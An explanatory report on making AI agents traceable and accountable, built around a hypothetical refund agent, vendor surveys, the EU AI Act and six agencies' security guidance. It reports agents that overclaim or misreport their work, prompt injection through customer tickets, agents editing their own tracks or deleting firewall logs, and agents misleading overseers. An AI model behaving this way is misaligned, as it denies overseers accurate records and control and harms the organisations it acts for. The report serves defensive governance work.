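# What security teams require of autonomous AI systems: traceability, accountability and access control

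## How AI agents act, and why their actions are hard to trace

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and takes actions through tools to reach a goal. A chatbot produces text for a person to act on, whereas an agent reads the database, sends the email or issues the payment itself, often with little supervision. Security teams, who decide which people and programs may use which systems, want these actions to be traceable, meaning that each one can be followed back through the steps, inputs and permissions that led to it. They also want a named person to be accountable for each action. The way agents work makes both harder to achieve than with an employee or an ordinary program.

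### One request, from instruction to side effect

In a hypothetical case, Dana, a support clerk at a retailer, asks the company's refund agent to settle a ticket from a customer who wants money back. The agent reads the ticket and the order, then has a payments sub-agent refund £180. The retailer requires a person's approval for refunds above £200, so this one goes through without it.

The refund agent is built around a large language model, which takes in text and returns text. The model connects to the retailer's systems only through an ordinary program called the orchestrator. When Dana's request arrives, the orchestrator sends the model the developers' standing instructions, Dana's words, a description of each tool the agent may use, and any notes from earlier tickets stored in the agent's memory. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a function, in this case the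 one that fetches a ticket. The orchestrator runs the function, adds the ticket's text to the input and sends everything back to the model, which then makes a tool call to fetch the order. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows the same loop and notes that an agent may go back for tools and data several times in one task.

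On the next pass, the model outputs a request for a sub-agent, an agent that does part of the task. The orchestrator starts the sub-agent as a second loop with its own instructions and tools, and passes it the text "refund £180 on this order". The model in that loop responds with a call to the refund function. The orchestrator forwards the call to the payments service with a credential, the digital proof that the caller may connect, and the service moves the money. Engineers call this transfer a side effect, a change outside the program that remains after the program stops. The sub-agent reports success, the refund agent closes the ticket, and Dana reads a short summary.

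Only the last call moves money, and it includes Dana's name only if someone designed the system to pass it along. No one wrote the sequence of steps into code, either. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six security agencies from five countries, warns that agents may act differently even on prompts that look identical, because models are partly random and the context varies. Given the same ticket tomorrow, the refund agent might look up the customer's earlier refunds first, or offer a voucher.

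### Scripts, people and agents

NIST describes authentication as verifying the identity of a user, process or device. Authorisation is the decision to grant or deny an authenticated caller access to a function or data, and NIST applies the term to programs as well as people. Logging means recording events so that somebody can examine them later.

For Dana's refund, the payments service checked the credential of service-account-7, a login that several of the retailer's programs share. It confirmed that the account may issue refunds, then logged "service-account-7 called refund". Every control worked as intended, but the designers had other kinds of callers in mind.

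Suppose one such caller is a script that the retailer runs every night to refund orders the courier has marked as lost. A reviewer can read the code, list every function it calls and permit only those. If a refund looks wrong, she can run the script again on the same data and reproduce the mistake. A shared login is poor practice here too, but she can learn much of what the log omits by reading the code.

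The other is a person. Dana is less predictable than a script, and her employer gives her more access than any single ticket needs. It can do so because of safeguards outside the software: she has training, a manager can ask her why she did something, and she can lose her job. NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity defines non-repudiation as protection against an individual who falsely denies having made a transaction. That protection depends on the individual having her own account.

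An agent fits neither case. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, note that a reader of a service's code can list the calls it will make, whereas an agent's model selects the action and composes the details during the run. They work for a vendor of agent controls and have an interest in making this difference look large, but the technical point holds. A reviewer who opens the refund agent's code finds a loop and a list of tools, but not the calls the agent will make. The organisation therefore has to grant authority while the plan is still incomplete, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*. Booth and colleagues leave open how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need.

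The instruction is also less specific. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, contrasts agents with software in which people press buttons and fill in forms. If Dana had clicked a button marked "Refund £180", the click would have recorded her decision. "Settle this ticket" leaves the amount, the method and the destination to the agent, so whether Dana authorised £180 becomes a matter of interpretation.

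The agent also reads the ticket, which was written by a customer who stands to gain from it. If the ticket contains a line telling the agent to send the money to a different card, the model receives that line in the same stream of text as Dana's request. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. Zhou and Zhang separate influence from authority. A ticket may properly influence the refund by supplying the order number, but nothing in it can authorise a payment. The model cannot reliably enforce that separation. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, planted such instructions in the files and outputs that agents met during 40 computing tasks. The instructions steered the agents successfully in 19.6% of attempts on average, though the 19 models tested included small and old ones and the rate ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%.

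Agents also use people's credentials. When an agent logs in as a person, Oswal and Cadeddu observe, every later log shows the person. South describes the same problem with calls that agents make on a user's behalf. Giving the agent a service account keeps its actions from being logged under Dana's name but creates other problems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual faults of these accounts, including long-lived credentials and standing permissions that nobody reviews. It adds that an agent is a greater risk than the usual holder of such an account because it chooses its actions as it runs and can delegate to other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario close to Dana's, in which an attacker takes over a scheduling component inside a support-ticket agent, uses permissions that the agent checked once and never rechecked,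 and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. If those agents shared service-account-7, the attacker's refund would leave the same log line as Dana's.

Agents can act faster than people can watch, which makes all this worse. Timing can also cause errors that are harder to notice. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent may carry on after its parent has changed the plan, and that a retry may repeat an operation whose outcome nobody knows. If the payments service is slow to answer and the orchestrator tries again, the customer could receive £360 in two payments, each under the £200 limit.

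### Asking the agent what happened

A manager who doubts one of Dana's refunds can ask Dana about it. An investigator can ask an agent the same question and will get a fluent answer. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested how far to trust such answers in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave agents built on twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, asked them to report how they had scoped the review, and compared the reports with transcripts of every tool call. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to open every file, even though reading a single line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The rate may well be lower for refunds, which are much shorter jobs than file reviews. Still, the finding means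 that investigators can't treat an agent's account as evidence that it did what it describes.

Agents' reports on their own work often leave things out, even when they contain no false claims. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that these reports mentioned only about one in eleven of the agents' actions. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed a database's setup, but its code discarded every command meant to do so. Because the collection includes only errors that users caught, it shows what such errors look like but not how often they occur.

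*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) concedes that an agent's stated reasons may be made up afterwards, but argues that they are still worth recording. Doctors' case notes and judges' opinions are self-reported too, and an investigator can test an agent's stated reasons against its actions. Such reasons do seem useful as leads. But a doctor can be called back, cross-examined and struck off, whereas the run that issued Dana's refund ended when the ticket closed. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) adds that agents may keep no memory from one session to the next and have no legal standing, and that any authority they have comes from a person or an organisation. The retailer can rewrite the refund agent's instructions or switch it off, but it cannot hold the agent to account for the £180. It therefore needs a record that does not depend on the agent's own account,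 and a person accountable for what the record shows.

### Accountability, auditability, auditing and observability

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) draws a workable distinction between accountability, auditability and auditing, terms that people, and especially vendors, use loosely. In its example, a company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of a member of staff. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Accountability is the ability to determine whether the agent complied with policy and who or what was responsible. A system is auditable if it keeps enough trustworthy evidence for anyone to determine this, and the paper divides auditability into five dimensions. Auditing means reconstructing the events, checking them against policy and assigning responsibility.

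Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition in their framework, but it matters in practice because an organisation can audit an incident only if it built in auditability beforehand. Auditability does not guarantee accountability, however. A retailer could keep perfect records of every refund and never look at them, or look at them and find that nobody owns the agent.

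The older security meaning of accountability is narrower. NIST defines it as a property that lets people trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity. A shared login prevents this because service-account-7 could be any of several programs. A unique login for the payments sub-agent would meet the definition, but the retailer wants a trail that doesn't end at a piece of software. Nian and colleagues ask for the whole chain of responsibility, from the user through each agent and tool to the service that acted.

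Observability is the engineers' term for being able to see how a running system behaves. An observability dashboard might show that Dana's request took fourteen seconds and six tool calls and raised no errors. That helps whoever has to keep the agent running, but the dashboard can leave out who approved what, and often nothing prevents someone from editing the data later. As Oswal and Cadeddu point out, a log that a party writes, stores and displays about its own behaviour is adequate for debugging but not for a dispute. The same data can serve both purposes if it is complete and protected enough.

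Explaining a model's internal workings is a separate task. Interpretability researchers study how the numbers inside a model produce its output. To audit the refund, the retailer needs the ticket, the tool calls, the amount and the permissions, all of which are outside the model. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026) therefore raises the question of what kinds of execution record could make agents accountable without full interpretability. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend interpretability tools as well, and an outside record cannot settle every dispute. It can show that the model read a ticket and chose £180, but not why it chose that amount rather than £150.

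### The disputed refund

Some time later the customer disputes the refund. The retailer's investigator opens the log and finds one relevant line: "service-account-7 called refund". The line is accurate. It leaves her unable to answer any of these questions:

- Did Dana start this, or another clerk, or an automatic job?
- Which of the programs that share the account made the call, and with which version of the model and its instructions?
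- How much money moved, for which order, and to which card?
- Did the refund agent ask for £180, or did the payments sub-agent arrive at the figure?
- What had the agents read beforehand, and did any of it contain instructions?
- What permission did the call rest on, and did that permission still hold when the money moved?
- Did any program compare the amount with the £200 limit?
- Did a failed or blocked attempt come first, and did a second refund follow?
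- Who at the retailer answers for the refund agent?
- Has anyone changed the log since?

Most of the answers existed while the agents ran. The support system had Dana's login, the orchestrator had the ticket's text and both agents' tool calls, and the payments service had the amount and the card. Each system kept or discarded its own part, and no common reference number linked the parts. The investigator may still recover some answers by matching times across whatever records the systems kept. But as Nian and colleagues point out, work after the event cannot add details that nobody captured, or protect a record retroactively.

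## What security teams say they want, and how much of it they have

The retailer's investigator is hypothetical, but her difficulty is common. Since late 2025, at least ten surveys have asked security staff how well they can identify, limit and trace their AI agents. Vendors that sell tools for doing this paid for eight of the surveys.

The most detailed survey on identity and access comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, a not-for-profit industry association, which questioned 228 IT and security professionals online in January 2026 (Baron, 2026). Aembit, which sells access management for agents and other software, funded the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The association's analysts interpreted the answers.

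### What they ask for

Respondents picked the capabilities that would most help them expand their use of agents safely. Real-time visibility into agents' actions came first with 52%, ahead of clear separation between agent and human identities (45%). About a third (32%) picked short-lived access for a single task, while 30% picked standard ways for agents to authenticate and the same share picked better protection against misuse through prompts. Only 24% picked an immediate kill switch.

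Baron takes the low score for the kill switch as a sign that security teams value continuous visibility above emergency shutdown. The score may also be low because teams believe they already have the switch. In the same survey, 64% were at least moderately confident that they could quickly revoke a misbehaving agent's access. The results also depend on which options the questionnaire offered. None of the six wishes was a named owner for each agent or a log that nobody can quietly edit, and the refund investigator needed both. When respondents wrote in their own words what worried them most about agents' access, the most common answers were excessive permissions (24%) and poor visibility into agents' behaviour (19%). The prompt steered them towards access but didn't give them a list of answers to choose from.

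### What they have

Many organisations identify their agents in several ways at once. In Baron's survey, 52% use an application or workload identity, which is issued to a piece of software, and 36% give the agent a dedicated identity. But 43% use a shared or generic service account, as the retailer does with service-account-7, and 31% let agents act under a human user's identity, which would put Dana's name on the agent's work.

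Other surveys put shared logins much lower. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 chief information security officers (CISOs) and other security executives, 21% said they rely on shared credentials or broadly privileged service accounts to govern agents' access. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports only 3%, from a survey of 202 technology and security leaders that the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran for the vendor Cequence. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. Baron's respondents could name every arrangement they used, while EMA's could say that they require unique identities but don't consistently enforce the rule. The 32.2% who gave that answer surely include some organisations with shared accounts.

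Responsibility for agents is just as scattered. Security decides how agents authenticate and what they can reach at 28% of the organisations in Baron's survey, developers or engineers at 21%, IT at 19% and the identity team at 9%, while 9% have no clear owner. When an agent does something unwanted, 28% would hold security or IT responsible, 25% the developers and 18% the business or product owner, while 15% did not know. These answers name departments, but the retailer wants a person to be responsible. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey report for the vendor Zenity, comes closer to measuring this. Only 15% of organisations said that more than three-quarters of their agents have a defined owner.

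Security teams rotate credentials, replacing them at intervals so that a stolen copy stops working. Baron found that 20% of organisations rotate agents' credentials continuously or at each use, 17% daily or weekly, and 21% monthly or less often. A further 9% rarely or never do it, and 33% of respondents did not know. Some of those who did not know may be among the 18% whose organisations use no agents. But a security team that does not know how long an agent's password lasts cannot tell how long a thief could use it. Secure authentication for a typical agent takes one to ten days of work, according to 43% of respondents. Baron gives this effort as a reason why teams fall back on shared accounts and long-lived credentials.

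Some 74% of respondents agree that agents often receive more access than they need, though only 21% agree strongly. This is plausible given how organisations set access. Only 18% base it on the agent's own permissions, while 23% use the permissions of whoever makes the request. If the refund agent used Dana's permissions, it could open everything Dana can, even when handling a single ticket.

### Telling agents from people, and tracing what they did

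Baron reports that 68% of respondents cannot "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from humans' actions, yet 69% agree that they can trace an agent's action back to its underlying context or initiator. These results look incompatible. If both questions went to the whole sample, at least 37% of respondents gave both answers.

They could do so honestly, because telling an agent's actions from a person's and tracing those actions are separate abilities. Suppose the refund agent runs under Dana's login. The investigator can trace the log to Dana, who did start the task, but cannot tell which entries under her name she made herself. If the agent runs under service-account-7 instead, every entry plainly comes from software, but none can be traced to Dana. The statement about tracing is also easy to agree with because "context or initiator" covers a trail that reaches a ticket or a workflow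 but never a person.

Most of the conflict, however, comes from how Baron groups the answers. The 68% counts everyone who didn't choose the top answer, including people who can tell the two apart fairly well. The 69% combines the 25% who strongly agree with the 44% who somewhat agree. Someone who can trace some agents, on some systems, with some effort, might reasonably choose "somewhat agree", and people tend to agree with statements in questionnaires. The top answers alone are consistent with each other and both low, with 32% able to distinguish very clearly and 25% strongly agreeing that they can trace.

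Summaries of this result tend to omit the word "very". Baron's summary says that 68% of organisations "cannot clearly distinguish" the two. By November, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) was reporting that 68% cannot reliably tell agents from humans in logs, although the question as Baron reports it does not mention logs. Stojan does warn that vendors sponsored the underlying surveys and that the surveys' methods differ.

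### Broad questions and narrow ones

An earlier survey supports the lower reading of Baron's figures. The Cloud Security Alliance collected 285 responses in September and October 2025 for *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Of the respondents, 28% said they can reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system across all their environments, and 46% said they can do so only in some. The 28% is close to Baron's 25% who strongly agree, and the combined 74% is close to Baron's 69%.

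The much-quoted figure from the same survey is that only 21% of organisations keep a real-time registry of their agents. Another 32% keep records that are not updated in real time, so about 53% have a list of some kind. EMA found that 47% lack a reliable inventory, which also leaves 53% with one. Real-time updating is also a demanding standard for a company with five agents. Many respondents were still at an early stage; the Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts the share with agents in production at 40%.

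In later surveys, too, the share shrinks when the question becomes more exact. The largest survey covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). Illumio, a vendor of network segmentation, published it (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

| Survey | Respondents and date | Broad measure | Narrow measure |
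|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance, for Strata | 285, September–October 2025 | 74% can trace agents' actions in at least some environments | 28% can in all of them |
| Baron, for Aembit | 228, January 2026 | 69% agree that they can trace an agent's actions | 25% strongly agree |
| Okta | 306, completed June 2026 | 47% are confident that they can identify all their agents | Under 30% strongly agree |
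| Mascellino, on EMA's survey for Cequence | 202, reported September 2026 | 94% are at least somewhat confident that agents have no excess access | 32.7% give agents least privilege |
| Zorz, on Illumio's survey | 1,100, reported October 2026 | 84% claim visibility into how AI reaches data and systems | 49% can see and audit every action |

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) gathered 418 responses in January 2026 in a survey for the vendor Token Security. Of the respondents, 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the previous year. The press release says that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents, but respondents reported only agents they had already found. Teams with good visibility should also find more such agents. Still, 41% had made these discoveries more than once, so high confidence evidently did not mean a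 complete list.

Proof after an incident is even scarcer. Stevenson, in *97% of Enterprises Expect a Major AI Agent Security Incident*, reports on a February 2026 survey of 300 leaders in security, fraud, identity and AI by the fraud-prevention vendor Arkose Labs. Only 26% were very confident that they could definitively prove that an agent had caused an incident. This figure, too, includes only the most confident respondents, and definitive proof is hard to get in many ordinary intrusions. EMA asked a more practical question, whether the organisation could produce a trail of everything one agent had done in the past 30 days. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*, 46% could not do so "easily and completely". That 46% would include both teams that need a week to assemble a full trail and teams that have no trail at all.

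### Surveys without a vendor sponsor

ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people and found that 43% were highly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leaders or regulators. One in five did not know who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm. ISACA names no sponsor for the poll, but it sells AI courses and credentials.

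The poll also casts doubt on the confidence about revocation in Baron's survey. More than half of ISACA's respondents, 56%, did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* adds that only 12% have a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and test it regularly. Part of the gap between the surveys could arise because ISACA asked about AI systems in general, and because many of its respondents work in audit or privacy and would not shut down a system themselves. Still, few organisations seem to have tested whether they can cut off an AI system, though many believe they can.

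Sounil Yu and Lenny Zeltser, two security practitioners, surveyed more than 300 security professionals in 2026. Zeltser (2026) mentions no sponsor in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*. The CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable for AI security decisions at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said accountability was shared with no primary owner, and another one in eight said their organisation had not decided who was accountable. Agents' identities, the data they work from and the software that connects models to tools were the assets least likely to have dedicated controls. These assets still had some protection, because respondents most often relied on general security tools they already had. Yet respondents most often named agents' identities and data as their biggest worries.

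### How far to trust the figures

If Baron's 228 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error for a share near one half would be about 6.5 percentage points at 95% confidence (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 228) ≈ 0.065). Even on that generous assumption, the lead of real-time visibility (52%) over separate identities (45%) could be due to chance. Stevenson gives a margin of 5.6 points for Arkose's 300 leaders and calls the results statistically valid.

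The formula covers only random sampling error, and these samples are not random. People who follow a security association or read a practitioner's blog may differ from those who do not, and people with an agent problem may be more willing to answer questions about one. A larger sample would not remove this bias. ISACA's 3,400 responses would reduce the random error to under two points, but any bias in who responded would remain. The surveys also cover different populations. Cequence's *Agents Without Guardrails* covers only organisations with at least 1,000 employees, while a third of Okta's respondents were in the UK. Okta reports that German CISOs had the highest confidence in their oversight of agents and some of the least mature governance, but only about 26 of its 306 respondents were from Germany.

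Respondents also answer for whole organisations they may only partly know, and they do not all mean the same thing by "agent". The Cloud Security Alliance itself sees signs of that confusion in the numbers of agents people reported in the Strata survey.

Survey sponsors sell products for the problems their surveys cover, and they influence which questions a survey includes and which answers reach the headline. But the answers do not always favor them. Lagonsin reports that only 27% of respondents in Illumio's survey said frontier AI had made network segmentation, which Illumio sells, more important.

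None of these percentages is a reliable industry-wide rate, and differences between two surveys that asked different questions do not establish a trend. Comparisons within one survey are more reliable because the same people answered both questions. Figures drop from broad to narrow measures in five surveys, each with a different sponsor, and the two unsponsored polls found similar doubts about investigation and responsibility. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that most organisations have some visibility into their agents and only a minority can trace them everywhere, though the surveys cannot establish whether that minority is 20% or 35%.

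### From wishes to requirements

Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI*, turns these concerns into a test. Praneetha Goli, an AI engineer at Capital One, wrote the article for *Infosecurity Magazine* in October 2026, after several incidents in which agents had worked around restrictions. A security team should be able to answer five questions about any agent:

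1. Who is this agent?
2. What is it allowed to do right now?
3. Why was this specific action allowed?
4. What did the agent consume before acting?
5. Can we stop it and reconstruct what happened?

Surveys mostly collect opinions about these matters, whereas Goli wants evidence. Goli points out that a least-privilege policy does not prove that an agent had least privilege at the time of an incident. Few organisations could show why an action was allowed. Mascellino reports that only 34.2% of EMA's respondents check an agent's authorisation when it acts, while others rely on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. The surveys contain even less information about what an agent had read. Yu and Zeltser's respondents worried about that material, but none of the figures above shows how many organisations record it.

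Goli's questions leave out one thing that the refund investigator needed, protection of the record itself. Jai Dargan, chief executive of the identity vendor Hydden, supplies it in an interview with Stojan, arguing that only an append-only record outside an agent's reach survives an agent that edits its own tracks. Goli would not ask for full evidence everywhere, since an agent that summarises public documents can do far less harm than one that moves money. For an agent like the retailer's, the surveys and the five questions together suggest these requirements:

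- **Inventory and owner:** a current list of agents, with a named owner, an approval record and the credentials each agent holds.
- **Identity:** a separate identity for each agent, and a record of the person or system on whose behalf it acted.
- **Access:** permissions that fit the present task and expire with it, and evidence of which permissions were in force at the time of each action.
- **Authorisation:** a decision on each consequential action by a component outside the model, which also records the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval.
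- **Inputs:** a record of what the agent read before it acted, where the material came from and when the agent retrieved it.
- **Linked record:** one trail that joins the task, tool calls, decisions, data access and messages between agents, in storage that the agents cannot alter.
- **Stopping:** a tested procedure to halt the agent, revoke its credentials and cancel any actions still in the queue.

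## What laws, standards and government guidance require

The European Union's AI Act is the closest legal counterpart to that list of requirements, but its relevant duties will not apply before December 2027. They will cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which probably excludes the retailer's refund agent. Cyber security agencies and standards bodies address agents most directly, but their advice is not binding on security teams.

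### When the AI Act applies, and to whom

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, divides the duties for high-risk systems mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. If the retailer bought its refund agent from a software company, the software company would be the provider and the retailer would be the deployer. If the retailer built the agent for its own use, it would be both.

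Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that Annex III of the Act lists by use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The lawmakers explained that technical standards and national supervision were running late. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

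Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the AI Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no changes to the duties on logs and oversight in Articles 12, 19 and 26.

Under the amended Article 111, the rules apply to a high-risk system that entered service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities must make their high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the designs change. This rule is hard to apply to agents, because a supplier may replace the underlying model, or an engineer may add a tool, without anyone considering it a redesign. Article 111 does not specify how large a change must be to count as significant. An organisation that plans to rely on this exemption should keep a dated record of such changes, because it may have to show that none of them was significant.

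### Which agents fall outside the high-risk rules

Annex III covers eight areas, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education and vocational training, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. Refunds for online orders are not among them. If the same retailer used an agent to rank job applicants, that agent would probably be high-risk.

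Even within the eight areas, Article 6 exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For example, the system might perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a later assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release and register the system.

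The Act also excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, and those developed and used solely for scientific research. It applies to companies outside the EU if the output of their systems is used in the EU. The retailer pays refunds in pounds, but the Act would still apply if it used its ranking agent to recruit in France.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the marketing promoted them. Many office assistants now on sale could be high-risk under this reading.

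Freshfields, another law firm, reads the draft as treating linked agents as one system, so a provider could not escape the rules by dividing a recruitment tool into an agent that reads CVs, one that scores them and one that sends rejections. Only a separable part that does purely procedural or preparatory work could fall outside the rules. According to Addleshaw Goddard, adding a human reviewer would not change the classification. The European Commission published the draft for comment on 19 May 2026, and even a final version would not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

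A deployer can also become a provider. Under Article 25, a retailer that used a general assistant not classed as high-risk to rank job applicants would take on the provider's duties for that system. The original supplier would have to cooperate and provide documentation, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Security teams should know this before a department repurposes an existing agent.

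The amended Act mentions agents by name only in a classification list, the new Annex XIV. The annex gives codes to types of AI so that the bodies that assess high-risk systems can state which types they are competent to check. Agentic AI is listed under a catch-all code for emerging technologies, which creates no separate duties for agents.

### Automatic logs, kept for six months

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification systems. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, the database searched, the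 input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

For every other high-risk system, the provider must decide which events are relevant. A line such as "service-account-7 called refund" would hardly serve any of the purposes in Article 12, so the article's general wording could require much of the information the refund investigator lacked. But the article does not mention the person on whose behalf an agent acted, the permission it relied on, or protection against later editing. A provider could argue in good faith that a log without these complies.

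Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatic logs, and Article 26 gives deployers the same duty. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions must keep them with the records that financial services law already requires.

Each duty covers only logs under that party's control. Records of an agent's actions are often spread across several companies, and a payments firm that is neither the provider nor the deployer of the agent may have no duty under these articles to keep its part. Article 25 partly addresses this by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools and components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Under the 2026 amendment,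 breaches of this duty can lead to a fine. A provider could use the agreement to obtain logs that a supplier holds, and a deployer could ask for similar terms in its own contracts.

Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum period for keeping logs is only six months. If a rejected job applicant complained after eight months, the employer might already have lawfully deleted the agent's logs, unless the system's purpose required keeping them longer.

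### Oversight by people

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately, first to the provider and then to the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, injuries, serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental-rights law.

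The provider has to make this oversight workable. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, stay alert to any tendency to trust its output too much, and override or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The Act requires human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Elsewhere, a company might satisfy Article 26 by assigning a trained employee to watch the ranking agent and stop it if necessary, even if the agent sends hundreds of rejections that nobody has read. Stopping the agent would not undo the rejections it had already sent.

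This employee is not necessarily the agent's owner either. Her job is to intervene, but someone else may have approved the agent, set its permissions and accepted the risk. Article 17 comes closer to requiring an owner. It makes providers set up an accountability framework that defines the responsibilities of management and staff, but companies that only deploy an agent have no equivalent duty.

### The guidance from six cyber security agencies

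The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with two US agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance is for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies, and deals mainly with agents built on large language models. It applies to both the refund agent and an agent that ranks applicants. It has no legal force, and its disclaimer describes it as general material. The agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing security programmes rather than as a separate discipline.

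The agencies sort the risks into five groups. Privilege risks arise when an agent has more access than its job needs, or when an attacker steals its identity. In their example, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's wide access to approve payments. Design and configuration risks come from earlier choices, such as checking permissions only at start-up, adding components that nobody vetted, or failing to separate one agent's environment from another's.

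Behaviour risks concern what an agent does with its access. An agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. It might also mislead its overseers or obey a malicious request. The guidance gives an example of the latter, in which an update agent deletes firewall logs because someone asked it to tidy up.

Structural risks come from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. The agencies describe a failure that no single bug would fully explain. A small flaw in orchestration makes agents replan and pass unclear subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then produce false outputs, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, whose instructions compromise another agent and expose sensitive data.

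### Accountability risks

Accountability risks, the remaining group, matter most for traceability. They include anything that prevents an organisation from working out what caused an action. In the Australian Signals Directorate's scenario, several agents jointly approve payments or update records, and the outcome is wrong. One agent plans, another retrieves information and a third acts, each within a narrow task. Their logs are in separate places, so nobody can easily tell which component or design choice caused the error, explain the outcome or demonstrate compliance.

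Keeping more logs does not necessarily solve this. The agencies note that long reasoning chains and large contexts produce enormous logs, many of them repetitive or loosely structured, in which important events are hard to find. Agents may also start sub-agents or extend delegation chains without their operators seeing it, and tools may act outside the monitoring system's coverage.

The agencies also count inaccuracy as an accountability risk. An agent with access to company documents may still answer from what its model learned in training, often without indicating this. A log of the documents an agent retrieved therefore does not prove that it based its decision on them. The category is rather loose, however, because it covers both errors by the agent and gaps in the evidence, such as missing logs, which require different controls.

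### What the agencies advise on identity, logs and approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to build each agent as a distinct principal, an entity that other systems can recognise and authorise separately, with its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also advise organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any that are not listed. To follow this advice, the retailer would have to stop using service-account-7.

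The agencies also recommend mutual transport layer security, in which both ends of a connection prove their identities, "to ensure non-repudiation". That overstates what the protocol does. It establishes who is connected at the time, but gives neither side a signed copy of each message to show to a third party later. An organisation that needs such proof has to add signatures to the requests or records.

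The logs should record tool use and its results in human-readable form, messages between agents, the information agents retrieve, and any changes to identities or privileges. The agencies recommend running agents in environments where they cannot write to the logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. They also want several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs. This is a sensible precaution, because the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often overstated their work. The agencies ask for logs that are both comprehensive and economical with storage, but they do not say which fields to keep when those aims conflict or how long to retain the logs.

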